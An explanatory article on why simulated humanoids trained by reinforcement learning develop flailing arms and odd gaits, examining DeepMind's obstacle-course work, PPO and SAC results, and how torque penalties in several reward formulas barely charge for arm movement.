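# Flailing arms and odd postures in simulated humanoids trained by reinforcement learning

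## How a simulated humanoid learns to walk

A simulated humanoid is a computer model of a jointed body, with a torso, two legs and two arms, that moves when motors turn its joints. Reinforcement learning trains such a body by trial and error. A program tries movements, a formula scores them, and the program shifts towards those that score well. Humanoids trained this way can run fast and stay upright, but many look odd doing it, with arms that wave about or stay up in the air. The best-known examples are from *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained humanoids to cross obstacle courses. They also released a video of the results.

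### The body

The humanoid exists inside MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid parts move when forces act on them and when they touch the ground. The body consists of rigid segments joined by hinges. A motor at a hinge applies a torque, or turning force. A body's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder built from two hinges has two. The torso adds six, because it can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes.

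Researchers often compare learning algorithms on a standard task called Humanoid, which is now part of Gymnasium, a free library of test tasks. Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page lists 17 motors: three at the abdomen, three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each shoulder and one at each elbow. Six of them therefore drive the arms, and none drive the ankles. The 17 motorized joints and the torso's six degrees of freedom give the body 23 in total.

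DeepMind's humanoid is similar and has 21 motors. Heess and colleagues give it 28 degrees of freedom, although 21 plus six for the movement of the whole body makes 27. They probably counted the numbers that describe the body's position, since MuJoCo uses four numbers for an orientation instead of three. A finding about one humanoid may not hold for the other.

### Where the task came from

Both bodies derive from a humanoid that Yuval Tassa, Tom Erez and Emanuel Todorov presented in 2012. Their controller used a model of the body's physics to plan a short stretch of movement, carried out the beginning of the plan, and then planned again, without any learning. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) writes that the MuJoCo locomotion tasks were originally a test for this controller, and thinks that its walking looks considerably better than the gaits that popular reinforcement learning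 methods usually find. That is a judgement by eye, and the two approaches did not necessarily pursue the same objective. Still, if Recht is right, the simulated body can walk decently, and the odd gaits come mostly from the training or the score.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, dropped the planning and trained a neural network from scratch on a simpler humanoid with 10 motors. They describe the resulting gait as fast, smooth and stable. Training took 1,000 rounds of 50,000 time steps each, or 5.8 days of simulated time, and ran in about two hours on a 16-core computer.

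A year later, OpenAI gathered tasks of this kind into a public collection, which Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) describe in *OpenAI Gym*. Every task has the same interface, so a researcher can plug in any algorithm and compare scores. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the updated and maintained version of that collection, also called Gymnasium. The humanoid has changed a little over time, and according to Gymnasium, one revision of its body makes older and newer training results impossible to compare.

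### One training cycle

Training adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what the body senses into motor commands. In the current Humanoid, the policy takes in 348 numbers, including joint angles, speeds and forces, and outputs 17 torques. The network's parameters start out random, so the torques are uncoordinated and the body falls over.

Each attempt is called an episode. The simulator starts the body upright, with tiny random variations in its pose. At each step, the policy outputs torques, MuJoCo computes how the body has moved 0.015 seconds later, and the reward function returns one number, which the program adds to a running total. An episode on Humanoid lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time.

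Most early episodes are much shorter, because a termination condition ends them when the body falls. Gymnasium ends the episode when the torso's height leaves the range of 1.0 to 2.0 metres. Heess and colleagues tried two rules, one that ended the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet and another that ended it when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. All three rules depend only on the positions of the torso, head and feet, so a humanoid with both arms straight up passes them as easily as one with its arms at its sides.

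After the program collects a batch of experience (128,000 time steps in DeepMind's benchmark runs with the humanoid), the learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The process then repeats with a new batch, without using any examples of people walking.

The reward for these tasks usually includes a survival bonus, a constant amount for each step on which the body has not fallen. Schulman and colleagues explain in their humanoid paper that without this bonus, the policy could do best by ending the episode as quickly as possible, which for a humanoid means falling over at once. The reward also subtracts penalties for effort and hard impacts, and an untrained policy hardly moves the body forward, so each step could bring a loss if there were no bonus.

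The bonus fixes that problem but can create another. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained simpler two-dimensional robots to hop and walk, and pointed out that a policy could get a fair score by learning to balance in place. One of the older algorithms in their comparison never got either robot to move forward. This could happen because a standing robot that leans forward slightly falls and loses the bonus for the rest of the episode, so every small change lowers its score even though walking would score far higher. Standing still is then a local optimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse although a quite different behaviour would score higher. A gait can also be a local optimum. For example, any gradual change from hopping on one leg to running on two may slow the body down along the way.

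Chance affects which of these behaviours a training run ends up in. The network's initial parameters, the starting poses and the variations the algorithm tries are all random, generated from a number called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed can end in different gaits. Researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds (nine runs per setting for the 2015 humanoid) and publish the average score, which does not show how the body moved in each run.

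### How the algorithms search

A policy that always did the same thing would never discover anything better, so every algorithm has to add some randomness. Algorithms differ in where they add it, which affects the gaits they produce.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), add randomness to the actions. At every time step, the policy network outputs a bell curve of possible torques for each motor, and the program draws the actual torque from that curve. Afterwards, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage (Â), which is how much more reward followed than the policy usually gets from that situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. All the torques in a time step share one advantage, so a chance arm swing that coincides with a good stride gets part of the credit. Large batches average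 out most of these accidents, though not necessarily all of them.

Both algorithms also limit how far one update can move the policy, because a big jump on the basis of limited data can ruin it. TRPO puts a ceiling on a statistical measure of the difference between the old policy and the new one, the KL divergence. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simpler way. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

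min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With that setting, once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, making it likelier still gains nothing in that update. The limit matters a great deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, none of them a humanoid, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same method without any limit averaged −0.39. DeepMind's humanoids came from a variant that replaces the clip with an adjustable penalty on the KL divergence and spreads the work over many machines. PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own experience, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). With any of these versions, a gait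 grows by small steps out of whatever gait the body already has.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also draws its torques at random, but it makes randomness part of the goal. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add a term to the reward at every step, so that the algorithm maximises the expected sum of

r + αH

where r is now the reward, H is the entropy of the policy (how widely it spreads its actions) and α sets how much that spread is worth. They describe the aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible". SAC stores past experience and reuses it, whereas TRPO and PPO need fresh data for each round of updates. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given action, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. Where several actions seem equally good, the policy gives them equal probability. Suppose, then,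 that the torque at a shoulder makes almost no difference to the score. SAC should keep that torque widely spread, and the arm should go on moving at random during training. This is an inference from the objective and not something that Haarnoja and colleagues measured. Anyone filming the finished policy can also remove the randomness by always using the centre of the bell curve.

Evolution strategies add the randomness to the network's parameters. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested on Humanoid, the program makes n copies of the parameters θ, adds different random noise σεᵢ to each copy, runs an episode with each, and records only the total reward Fᵢ. It then updates

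θ ← θ + η · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where η is the step size and σ the size of the noise. In words, the parameters move towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. The method that Recht calls random search is essentially the same idea. It suits large numbers of computers, because the machines only have to exchange single numbers: Salimans and colleagues needed about 11 hours to solve Humanoid on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

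The two kinds of noise lead to different exploration. Over a full episode of Humanoid, PPO makes 17,000 random draws, one per motor per step. Many of them cancel out, and the body jitters around its current gait. An evolution strategy adds noise to each copy once, and the copy follows the altered rule for the whole episode, so it can try a consistently different way of moving. Salimans and colleagues suspect that this difference in exploration explains why evolution strategies produced some gaits, such as walking backwards, that they never saw with TRPO.

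### "Simple" and "sparse" rewards

Rewards in this field arrive at every time step, about 67 times per simulated second on Humanoid, which gives the learning algorithm almost immediate feedback on whether a change made the body faster. In reinforcement learning, a reward that rarely arrives is called sparse. A humanoid with a sparse reward, such as one point for crossing a finish line and nothing before that, would probably never learn to walk, because random twitching would never carry it to the line.

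Heess and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded their humanoid mainly for speed along the track, with a bonus for not falling and deductions for torque and for straying from the centre line. The reward did not specify that the humanoid should alternate its legs or face forwards, or where its arms should be. A "simple reward" is a reward of this kind, with few terms and forward speed as the main one. Researchers usually adjusted the reward by hand until the gait came out right, and the DeepMind team wanted to know whether varied terrain could produce skilled movement without that.

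When the task is described only briefly, many different movements can earn the same or nearly the same reward. Heess and colleagues call this redundancy in the task specification, and they give it and local optima as reasons why the humanoid was harder to train than their simpler bodies. If redundancy explains an odd gait, a more natural one would score no better, whereas if a local optimum explains it, a higher-scoring gait exists that training did not find. Waving arms could in principle come from either, but the movement itself incurs a deduction, because the torque penalty for motor effort covers the arms as well as the legs.

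## What researchers saw and reported

### DeepMind's obstacle courses

Heess and colleagues at DeepMind turned to varied terrain partly because hand-tuned rewards were brittle. They reported that even a slight change to such a reward could cause unexpected behaviour.

The researchers had two reasons to expect varied terrain to work better. First, if a course has obstacles of every difficulty, the policy can clear some by luck early in training and build on those successes. Second, they suspected that peculiar gaits were a kind of overfitting, in which training settles on a movement that works in one narrow setting and fails elsewhere. On flat ground, for example, hopping and running might earn about the same reward. On a course with gaps and walls, hopping should fail more often and earn less, which should steer training towards running.

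This argument is more convincing for legs than for arms. Varied terrain can only discourage habits that make the terrain harder to cross. A humanoid can clear a gap with both hands above its head, and unless that posture upsets its balance, hurdles and walls won't discourage it either.

The courses resembled levels in a platform game. A program generated a new one for every episode, using hurdles, gaps, slalom walls, platforms to jump onto or duck under, and variable terrain with ramps and hills. A planar walker (a torso on two legs that moves only in a vertical plane), a quadruped and a humanoid ran on them. Besides its own joints, the humanoid sensed the height of the ground from 1.2 metres behind it to 5.6 metres ahead, so it could prepare for obstacles.

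The planar walker learned to crouch under platforms and jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and it did so reliably across random seeds. Heess and colleagues also found that it learned faster when the hurdles grew gradually taller along the course. The quadruped learned to turn left and right around walls, although it earned reward only for moving forward. Training on hurdles made both bodies somewhat better at coping with unfamiliar changes, such as slopes or different friction. These results support the premise, but neither of these simpler bodies has arms, and the team did not publish the same measurements for the humanoid.

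### What the humanoid did

The researchers trained the humanoid on gaps, hurdles, slalom walls, variable terrain and mixtures of these. It learned to run, jump across gaps, and get over hurdles and around walls. They then put it on see-saws and pushed its torso with random forces, and judged by eye that it coped moderately well.

The humanoid was much less predictable than the other bodies. Heess and colleagues attribute its "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits" to redundancy and local optima. The learning algorithm, the way it explored, the reward, the termination condition and the network's initial parameters could all affect the result. Even with identical settings, different random seeds led to significantly different behaviour.

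The researchers sorted these differences into two groups. Some accompanied differences in learning speed or final score, which suggested that the weaker runs had ended in a local optimum. Others did not, which suggested alternative solutions that were about equally good. If so, each explanation is correct for some of the gaits. The paper does not match particular gaits to scores or say how many humanoid runs there were, so readers cannot tell whether a humanoid with waving arms was one of the weaker runs or scored as well as the tidy ones.

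The termination condition raises a similar problem, because the team's two rules could plausibly favour different gaits and the published results do not separate the gaits by rule. One rule is based on the head's distance from the feet and the other on its height above the ground. If the program measures height from the floor of the course, a body standing on a hurdle can crouch further under the height rule than under the distance rule.

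On every terrain, the team also obtained several humanoids that performed well and moved in a way the researchers found visually pleasing. This is probably the most neglected result in the paper. A simple reward can lead to flailing but does not have to, at least if a researcher can train several humanoids and choose among them.

The video shows several solutions for each terrain, and Heess and colleagues state that they included less appealing ones. They chose the clips to show variety, so strange gaits could have been more or less common in training than in the video.

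### The arms in the video

The paper discusses running, jumping and turning, but it does not describe what the humanoid's arms do. The arm movements appear in the video, and people who watched it described them in writing. Science Space & Robots' *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* (2017) describes legs that move in a familiar way while the arms flail or stay above the head. Neowin's *Google's AI has taught itself some weird walking techniques in virtual space* describes a humanoid that crosses from plank to plank by hopping sideways on one foot, dragging the other behind it and spinning its leading arm like a propeller.

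These reports are good evidence that the movements occurred, since anyone can check them against the clips, but poor evidence of what the arms were for. Science Space & Robots noted that the humanoid never uses its arms to pull itself over a barrier, which suggests that they had no part in climbing, though they might still have helped with balance. A swinging arm pushes back on the torso, but a viewer cannot see how large that effect is or whether the body would have fallen without it.

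In *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, a DeepMind blog post that accompanied the paper, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) wrote that the emergent movements "often do not look human-like" because they have to emerge from scratch. They were introducing a companion paper that used recordings of people. "Often" is vague, but it suggests that the strange clips were not rare accidents. Their explanation shows why a humanoid has no particular reason to move like a person, but not why some runs came close anyway, since the visually pleasing gaits had also emerged from scratch.

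Five years later, in the post *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, DeepMind looked back on the obstacle courses and called the movement patterns "unnatural (albeit amusing)" and impractical for uses such as robotics. By then DeepMind was presenting a method that learns from human and animal movement, so it had an incentive to stress the older approach's faults. Still, the description agrees with what the team had written in 2017.

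### Humanoids trained with PPO

The same month, the paper that introduced PPO also showed a running humanoid, with a different body from DeepMind's and from the standard Humanoid. Schulman and colleagues used Roboschool, a free set of simulated robots from OpenAI that runs on another physics engine, Bullet. They trained the humanoid on three tasks. In the first, it only had to run forwards. In the second, called Flagrun, it chased a target that moved every 200 time steps, or sooner if the humanoid reached it. The third added cubes that pelted the humanoid, which also had to get up off the ground.

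The paper gives the learning curves for these tasks and a series of still frames in which the robot runs towards a target, turns and runs towards the next one. The text does not discuss posture or arms, so any description of these PPO humanoids' arms has to come from the frames or from videos. A few frames cannot show whether an arm is swinging in rhythm or thrashing.

In its announcement of Roboschool, OpenAI wrote that the flag-chasing humanoids were slower and less natural-looking than the ones that only ran forwards, although they could steer and recover from many more situations. The harder task made the behaviour more robust, as DeepMind would have predicted, but apparently made it look worse, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a richer task produces better movement. However, the comparison was not controlled, and turning towards a moving flag may require less elegant movement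 than running in a straight line.

The announcement also offers an explanation for the arm movements. OpenAI believed that the humanoid sometimes "uses its arms to store information". The policy network had no memory, so at each time step it could respond only to the current sensor readings, which included the angles of the humanoid's joints. If the network raised an arm at the start of a turn, the arm's new position would be part of its input at the next step, and it could respond differently than if the arm were down.

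If this explanation is correct, an odd arm position can raise the score, and a humanoid with its arms fixed at its sides would do worse. Neither redundancy nor a local optimum would then account for the posture. The announcement reports no test of this, but a researcher could fairly easily lock the arms and see whether the score falls, or give the network its own memory and see whether the arms move less. DeepMind's benchmark runs with the humanoid also used a network without memory, so the same thing could in principle have happened there.

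The announcement does not name the algorithm that trained these humanoids. OpenAI used PPO for Roboschool robots that a person can steer with a keyboard, but its comments about arms and natural-looking walks may not be about PPO policies.

In the release notes for a Roboschool update, OpenAI (2017) described the new version of Flagrun as "much more likely to develop a symmetric gait". This suggests that lopsided gaits were not rare in the previous version. The wording also implies that symmetry depended partly on luck, although the notes include no figures for either version.

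### Humanoids trained with SAC

Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC on two humanoids. One was the first version of the standard Humanoid from OpenAI's collection. The other came from rllab, a separate collection of test tasks, and had 21 motor commands per step instead of 17. "The SAC humanoid" can therefore refer to either body.

They trained five runs per algorithm, each with a different seed, and plotted the average, best and worst scores. SAC learned both tasks, while an older algorithm, DDPG, made no progress on either. On the rllab humanoid, they also plotted five individual runs of SAC next to five runs of a version without the entropy term or random actions. SAC's scores were much more consistent across runs.

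None of this shows how the humanoids moved. The researchers do not mention arms or posture in the main text and only link to a page of videos.

For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues turned off the randomness in the policy's actions and used the average action. If the videos were recorded with the same setting, any flailing in them was something the policy had learned to do, or at least had never learned to stop.

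### Newer reports of unnatural movement

The problem has continued beyond those two algorithms. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compares scores with people's opinions. It uses a humanoid with 56 controllable joints from the DeepMind Control Suite, DeepMind's set of test tasks. On five of the paper's eight tasks, the reward is proportional to forward speed. One controller came from TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. The other, Puppeteer, used the same algorithm but first learned to copy motion capture (recorded human movement).

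The two controllers earned similar scores on all but one task. The researchers then showed 46 students pairs of clips, each about ten seconds long, and asked which movement they preferred. The students rated the two equally natural in 4 per cent of responses and never rated TD-MPC2 as more natural. Redundancy would produce this combination of similar scores and different ratings.

The exception was a staircase, where TD-MPC2 scored higher than Puppeteer by rolling up the stairs. The reward was for speed and rolling was faster, so the more natural behaviour scored lower. Neither redundancy nor a local optimum explains this. At least some strange movement, then, is a good way to get a high reward. This doesn't show that the same is true of waving arms, which have no obvious advantage.

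Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison at Meta in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. They used TD3, an algorithm that reuses stored experience as SAC does, to train a humanoid from scratch for each of 45 rewards, which covered many kinds of behaviour, including jumping and moving forward. They compared the results with those of a single model that had been trained using about 29 hours of motion capture and received no further training for the individual rewards.

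TD3 averaged about 250, against 152 for the motion-capture model. Yet 50 human evaluators judged that the two solved the tasks about equally often, and rated the motion-capture model more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 in only 4 per cent. TD3 had evidently gained a lot of reward for something that people did not regard as part of the task. Tirinzoni and colleagues blame underspecified rewards, which seems right, but the difference in score does not measure how much reward a humanoid loses by moving naturally. TD3 had trained on each reward separately, and the researchers reported its best run out of five, so it would probably have scored higher even if it had moved naturally.

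Other recent papers mention the problem more briefly. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025), on a full-sized robot, attributes it to the large number of joints, which allow many asymmetric or unstable gaits. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) calls natural walking without motion capture "an open challenge", but acknowledges that carefully designed rewards can produce impressively natural gaits under the right conditions. Both remarks come from surveys of earlier work, so they reflect what researchers in the field believe more than new observations.

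*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), which also uses a humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, includes a reward for arm position. Its basic reward increases with forward motion and decreases with large torques or as the head drops. The separate arm reward is for holding one of three poses: arms in front of the body, straight up, or out to the sides in a T. The program picks a pose at random for each episode and allows a margin of about 30 degrees at the joints. This design treats arm position as a matter of style that the walking reward does not specify, but it does not show where the arms would go without the extra reward.

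Such remarks are common in papers on making humanoids move better, because they describe the problem to be solved. The original PPO and SAC papers were about learning algorithms, and they reported scores without discussing movement style. Benchmarks can also encourage researchers to report scores alone. *HumanoidBench* (2024), a collection of 12 locomotion and 15 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot with dexterous hands, lists complex dynamics, coordination between body parts and long tasks as the main challenges, but not natural movement. If a benchmark paper doesn't mention odd gaits, that is therefore only weak evidence that the gaits looked normal.

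### Measuring naturalness

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how natural a gait is. The Puppeteer study supplemented its survey with two rough indicators on the hurdles task, each averaged over three seeds. Puppeteer's torso was 96 centimetres above the ground on average, compared with 86 for TD-MPC2, and its training episodes lasted about 101 steps, compared with 71. The lower torso height suggests that TD-MPC2 ran in more of a crouch. Episode length mostly reflects how soon the humanoid fell, and a clumsy-looking gait can be very stable. Neither indicator is very sensitive to arm position.

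Human ratings come closer to what "natural" means, but in both studies people only compared a controller trained on rewards alone with one that had learned from recordings of people. Their answers show which looked better, and give little idea of how strange the other one looked. The published percentages also do not separate the arms from the rest of the body, so a rater who disliked a clip might have been reacting to a crouch, a limp or a roll up the stairs.

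Flailing would not be hard to measure directly. The simulator computes the angle of every joint at every time step, so a researcher could calculate how much of an episode the hands are above the shoulders, or how differently the left and right arms move. Measuring this for every seed, including runs that never appear in a video, would show how often the arms flail and whether humanoids that flail score any worse.

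## What the reward formulas charge for moving the arms

Whether flailing lowers a humanoid's score depends partly on how many points the reward formula deducts for arm movement. The torque penalty covers the arms, but the deduction is very small compared with the reward for running. The simple explanation that humanoids flail because the reward ignores their arms is therefore nearly right.

### DeepMind's formula

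At every time step, Heess and colleagues gave their humanoid the reward

r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02||u||² + 0.02

Its parts are:

- min(v_x, v_max): one point for each metre per second of speed along the track, up to a cap that the researchers usually set to 4 m/s.
- 0.005(v_x² + v_y²): a small deduction that grows with speed, where v_y is sideways speed.
- 0.05y²: a deduction for being y metres from the centre line.
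- 0.02||u||²: the torque penalty. Here u is the list of 21 motor commands, and ||u||² is the sum of their squares.
- 0.02: the survival bonus.

A humanoid that runs at 4 m/s along the centre line earns 4 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 3.94 points per step before the torque penalty. The penalty depends on the size of the commands, and the paper doesn't give their range. We assume they run from −1 to 1, which is a reasonable guess because two of the authors, Tassa and Erez, also worked on DeepMind's Control Suite, where commands have that range. We also assume that six of the 21 motors drive the arms, as they do in a similar body that DeepMind later released.

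At full effort, each arm motor adds 1 to the sum of squares. The six together lower the reward by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 points per step, or about 3 per cent. Running all 21 motors at full effort lowers it by 0.42 points, or about 11 per cent.

Full effort gives the maximum penalty, and most waving would incur a much smaller one. Because the penalty grows with the square of the command, half effort brings a quarter of the penalty, or 0.03 points. If the commands rise and fall smoothly between −0.5 and 0.5, as they might in a regular swing, the average penalty is 0.015 points, or 0.4 per cent of the reward. These estimates also depend on the guess about the range. If the limit were 0.4 instead of 1, the penalty for even full arm effort would be only 0.5 per cent of the reward.

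Below the speed cap of 4 m/s, moving about 0.12 m/s faster offsets the penalty for full arm effort. Above the cap, extra speed adds no reward, and the penalty on speed lowers the total slightly, from 3.94 at 4 m/s to 3.90 at 5 m/s. A humanoid that has reached the cap therefore can't offset the arm penalty by going faster.

The humanoid can still make up for this penalty by staying upright. A fall ends the episode, so the humanoid loses nearly four points for every step it would otherwise have run. At 4 m/s, full arm effort offsets its penalty if it makes the average run just over 3 per cent longer.

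### The benchmark formulas

The standard Humanoid has a different formula. Gymnasium gives it as

r = 5 + 1.25v_x − 0.1||u||² − contact cost

where 5 is the survival bonus and the contact cost is a deduction for hard impacts. The speed has no cap. The torque penalty has five times the weight that it has in DeepMind's formula, but the commands only run from −0.4 to 0.4, so one motor at full effort adds just 0.16 to the sum of squares. Six arm motors at full effort cost 0.096 points per step. At 4 m/s the humanoid earns 10 points per step before deductions, so this is about 1 per cent.

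Full arm effort subtracts 96 points over a full episode, and each metre of forward progress adds about 83. To break even, the humanoid has to get about 1.15 metres further in the 15-second episode, in which it covers 60 metres at 4 m/s. Preventing a fall is worth much more, because ten timesteps of running, or 0.15 seconds, earn about enough to offset the arm penalty for the whole episode.

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, describe a humanoid with 21 motors and commands from −1 to 1. The reward per step always lies between 0 and 1, and the target speed is 1 m/s for the walking task and 10 m/s for the running task. Their paper doesn't print the formula, but ManiSkill, another free library of simulated robot tasks, has adapted the code. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, the version closest to the original multiplies four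 factors:

r = speed × standing × upright × effort

The speed factor is the horizontal speed divided by the target, up to 1. The next two factors equal 1 when the head is at least 1.4 metres above the ground and the torso is close to vertical, and they shrink as the body sinks or tips over. The effort factor is

1 − (average of the squared commands) / 5

With six of the 21 motors at full effort, the average is 0.286 and the humanoid loses 5.7 per cent of its reward. With all 21 at full effort, it loses 20 per cent. ManiSkill has disabled this version in favour of simpler ones, and its speed factor may not match DeepMind's exactly. Any mismatch could change the speed needed to make up for the lost reward, but not the percentages, because the effort factor multiplies everything else.

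The table compares the three formulas for a humanoid that runs upright at 4 m/s, leaving out the contact cost.

| | DeepMind's obstacle courses | Gymnasium's Humanoid | Control Suite running task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limit | 1 (assumed) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reward per step before effort | 3.94 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Cost of full arm effort | 0.12 (3%) | 0.096 (1%) | 0.023 (5.7%) |
| Cost of full effort in all motors | 0.42 (11%) | 0.27 (2.7%) | 0.08 (20%) |
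| Extra speed that repays full arm effort | 0.12 m/s, only below the cap | 0.08 m/s | 0.24 m/s |

The percentages can mislead because they depend on the size of the survival bonus. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) subtracted the bonus while training on the standard Humanoid because it had encouraged standing still. Without the bonus, a humanoid running at 4 m/s earns 5 points per step instead of 10, and the penalty for full arm effort rises from 1 to 1.9 per cent of the reward. The extra speed needed to offset the penalty is still 0.08 m/s, so it is a better measure for comparing gaits that don't fall.

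The range of the commands matters as much as the torque weight in the formula. ManiSkill's current running task uses the same bonus, speed weight and torque weight as Gymnasium's formula, each divided by ten, on a body with 21 motors. If its commands run from −1 to 1, the penalty for full arm effort is 6 per cent of the reward at 4 m/s, compared with 1 per cent in Gymnasium. Two researchers could therefore both report using "the standard penalty" but penalize arm effort by amounts that differ sixfold.

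### Effort is not movement

The torque penalty is based on motor commands. If all the commands to an arm are zero, the arm is limp and swings as the torso bounces and turns, without adding to the penalty. Keeping the arm still would take some torque, so a still arm can incur a larger penalty than a limp one.

DeepMind's *humanoid.xml* (2021), which defines the released version of the body, makes this quite plausible. Each shoulder joint has a weak spring that pulls it towards a neutral angle and a little damping that slows it down. Most hip joints have springs 10 times as stiff, the rest have springs 20 times as stiff, and all have 25 times the damping. The elbow has no spring. An arm on this body should swing easily when the torso shakes.

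The body's neutral pose, with every joint at zero, is also unusual and would look strange on a person running. The upper arms point forwards, outwards and down, the forearms point forwards, inwards and up, and each hand is 36 centimetres in front of its shoulder, at shoulder height.

Holding that pose against gravity incurs only a small penalty. MuJoCo gives solid parts the density of water unless the file specifies otherwise, so the shapes in the file imply an arm weight of about 2.9 kilograms. With the torso upright and still, the arm's weight exerts a torque of about 5 newton-metres at the shoulder. Each of the shoulder's two motors can produce 20 newton-metres, and together they can hold the arm up with commands smaller than 0.2 in size. The squared commands for both arms add up to about 0.13, compared with 6 at full effort. DeepMind's 2017 formula would subtract 0.0026 points per step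 for this, or less than 0.1 per cent of the reward. An arm that points straight up needs even less torque, because its weight presses down through the shoulder.

Running would add to these loads, so the actual penalty would be somewhat higher, though still far below the penalty for motor-driven flailing.

The penalty also depends on the size of each command, regardless of how strong the motor is. In the same file, a full command produces 20 newton-metres at a shoulder joint and 120 at the hip joint that swings the leg, and both add 1 to the sum of squares. The same torque therefore adds 36 times as much to the penalty at the shoulder as at the hip. If a movement needs a lot of torque, the penalty is smaller when the legs supply it.

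On the other hand, squaring favours spreading the work across motors. One motor at full effort adds 1 to the sum, whereas two equally strong motors at half effort add 0.5. If the arms can take over some of the balancing from the abdomen, the sum may fall even though more motors are working, so penalising effort could encourage arm movement.

### What the formulas leave out

Describing the positions and speeds of all the Control Suite humanoid's parts takes 54 numbers, and its commands take another 21. DeepMind's reward formula for a similar humanoid reduces all of this to four quantities: speed along the track, sideways speed, distance from the centre line and total effort. The specification is redundant because two movements that match on these four earn the same reward at that step, whatever else the body is doing.

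The four terms don't include the position of the arms or any other body part. For two simpler bodies, the planar walker and the quadruped, Heess and colleagues added a small reward for keeping the torso upright. They also reduced the walker's reward when its torso was too high or too low. The humanoid can take more odd postures than either, but its reward had no posture term. Only the termination condition limited its posture, and that condition didn't involve the arms.

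The direction the body faces doesn't affect the reward either, so the humanoid earns the same for a given speed along the track whether it runs forwards, backwards or sideways. The terrain sensors may not have given running forwards an advantage. The grid of height measurements moved along the track with the body, but Heess and colleagues don't describe it as turning when the body did. If it didn't turn, a humanoid running backwards would still have sensed the hurdles coming up.

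Tassa and colleagues, who designed the Control Suite, warn that it is easy to write tasks that a program can solve by unexpected "cheats", and they ran several learning algorithms on every task to find such problems. Yet they list running backwards or sideways among the possible solutions for the humanoid, without treating it as a fault. The speed factor in the ManiSkill adaptation goes further than DeepMind's 2017 formula by counting horizontal speed in any direction.

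The reward formulas have no separate term for left-right symmetry. If the body and the course are symmetrical, every gait has a mirror image that earns the same reward, so spinning the right arm is worth as much as spinning the left. Squaring the commands slightly favors sharing effort evenly between the two sides, but it doesn't require them to move alike or take turns.

The penalty also doesn't account for how smoothly the arms move. It depends only on the size of the command at each step, so a command that stays at 0.5 receives the same penalty as one that flips between 0.5 and −0.5 at every step.

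Designers can add such terms. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* documents a later variant of the task that has separate rewards for pointing the torso and the head in the direction of travel.

The formula leaves posture out, but posture can still affect the total score through the physics. A humanoid that faces backwards has to run with knees that bend the other way, which will probably affect its speed and its risk of falling. Arms influence speed less than legs do, so this indirect effect is likely to be weakest for the arms.

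### Costs that the simulator lacks

One reason people don't run with their arms in the air is that their shoulders get tired. Simulated motors don't tire, and a full command produces as much torque on the last step as on the first. Most people can hold their arms up for the 15 seconds that a full Humanoid episode lasts, so this difference may matter less than it seems. But people learn to move over many years and carry habits from long walks into short ones, whereas the humanoid has trained only on short attempts.

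The simulated humanoid also feels no pain. Each joint in the released model has a limited range, but an arm can slam into the end of that range repeatedly with no penalty beyond the one for the motor command. The closest thing to pain is the contact cost in the standard Humanoid's formula, but according to Gymnasium, a bug kept it at zero in version 4 of the task. Even a working contact cost would not increase when an arm waves in free air, and DeepMind's 2017 formula has no such term.

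Heat is a problem for real robots. An electric motor's torque is proportional to its current, and its main source of heat is proportional to the square of the current, so heating grows with the square of the torque. The torque penalty does too, which makes it a rough stand-in for heat. Unlike heat, though, the penalty doesn't build up over time, so the penalty for a given torque is the same whether the motor has worked hard for the past ten seconds or been idle.

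MuJoCo can now simulate motor heating. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* describes a type of motor whose wire windings heat up with use. Hotter windings have more electrical resistance, so the same voltage produces less current and less torque. MuJoCo added this motor in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), almost nine years after DeepMind's obstacle courses. A designer has to choose it and supply its thermal properties, and the 2021 humanoid file uses plain motors without temperature. Even with the new motor, heat would only weaken the arms, without reducing the reward unless the designer added a term for it.

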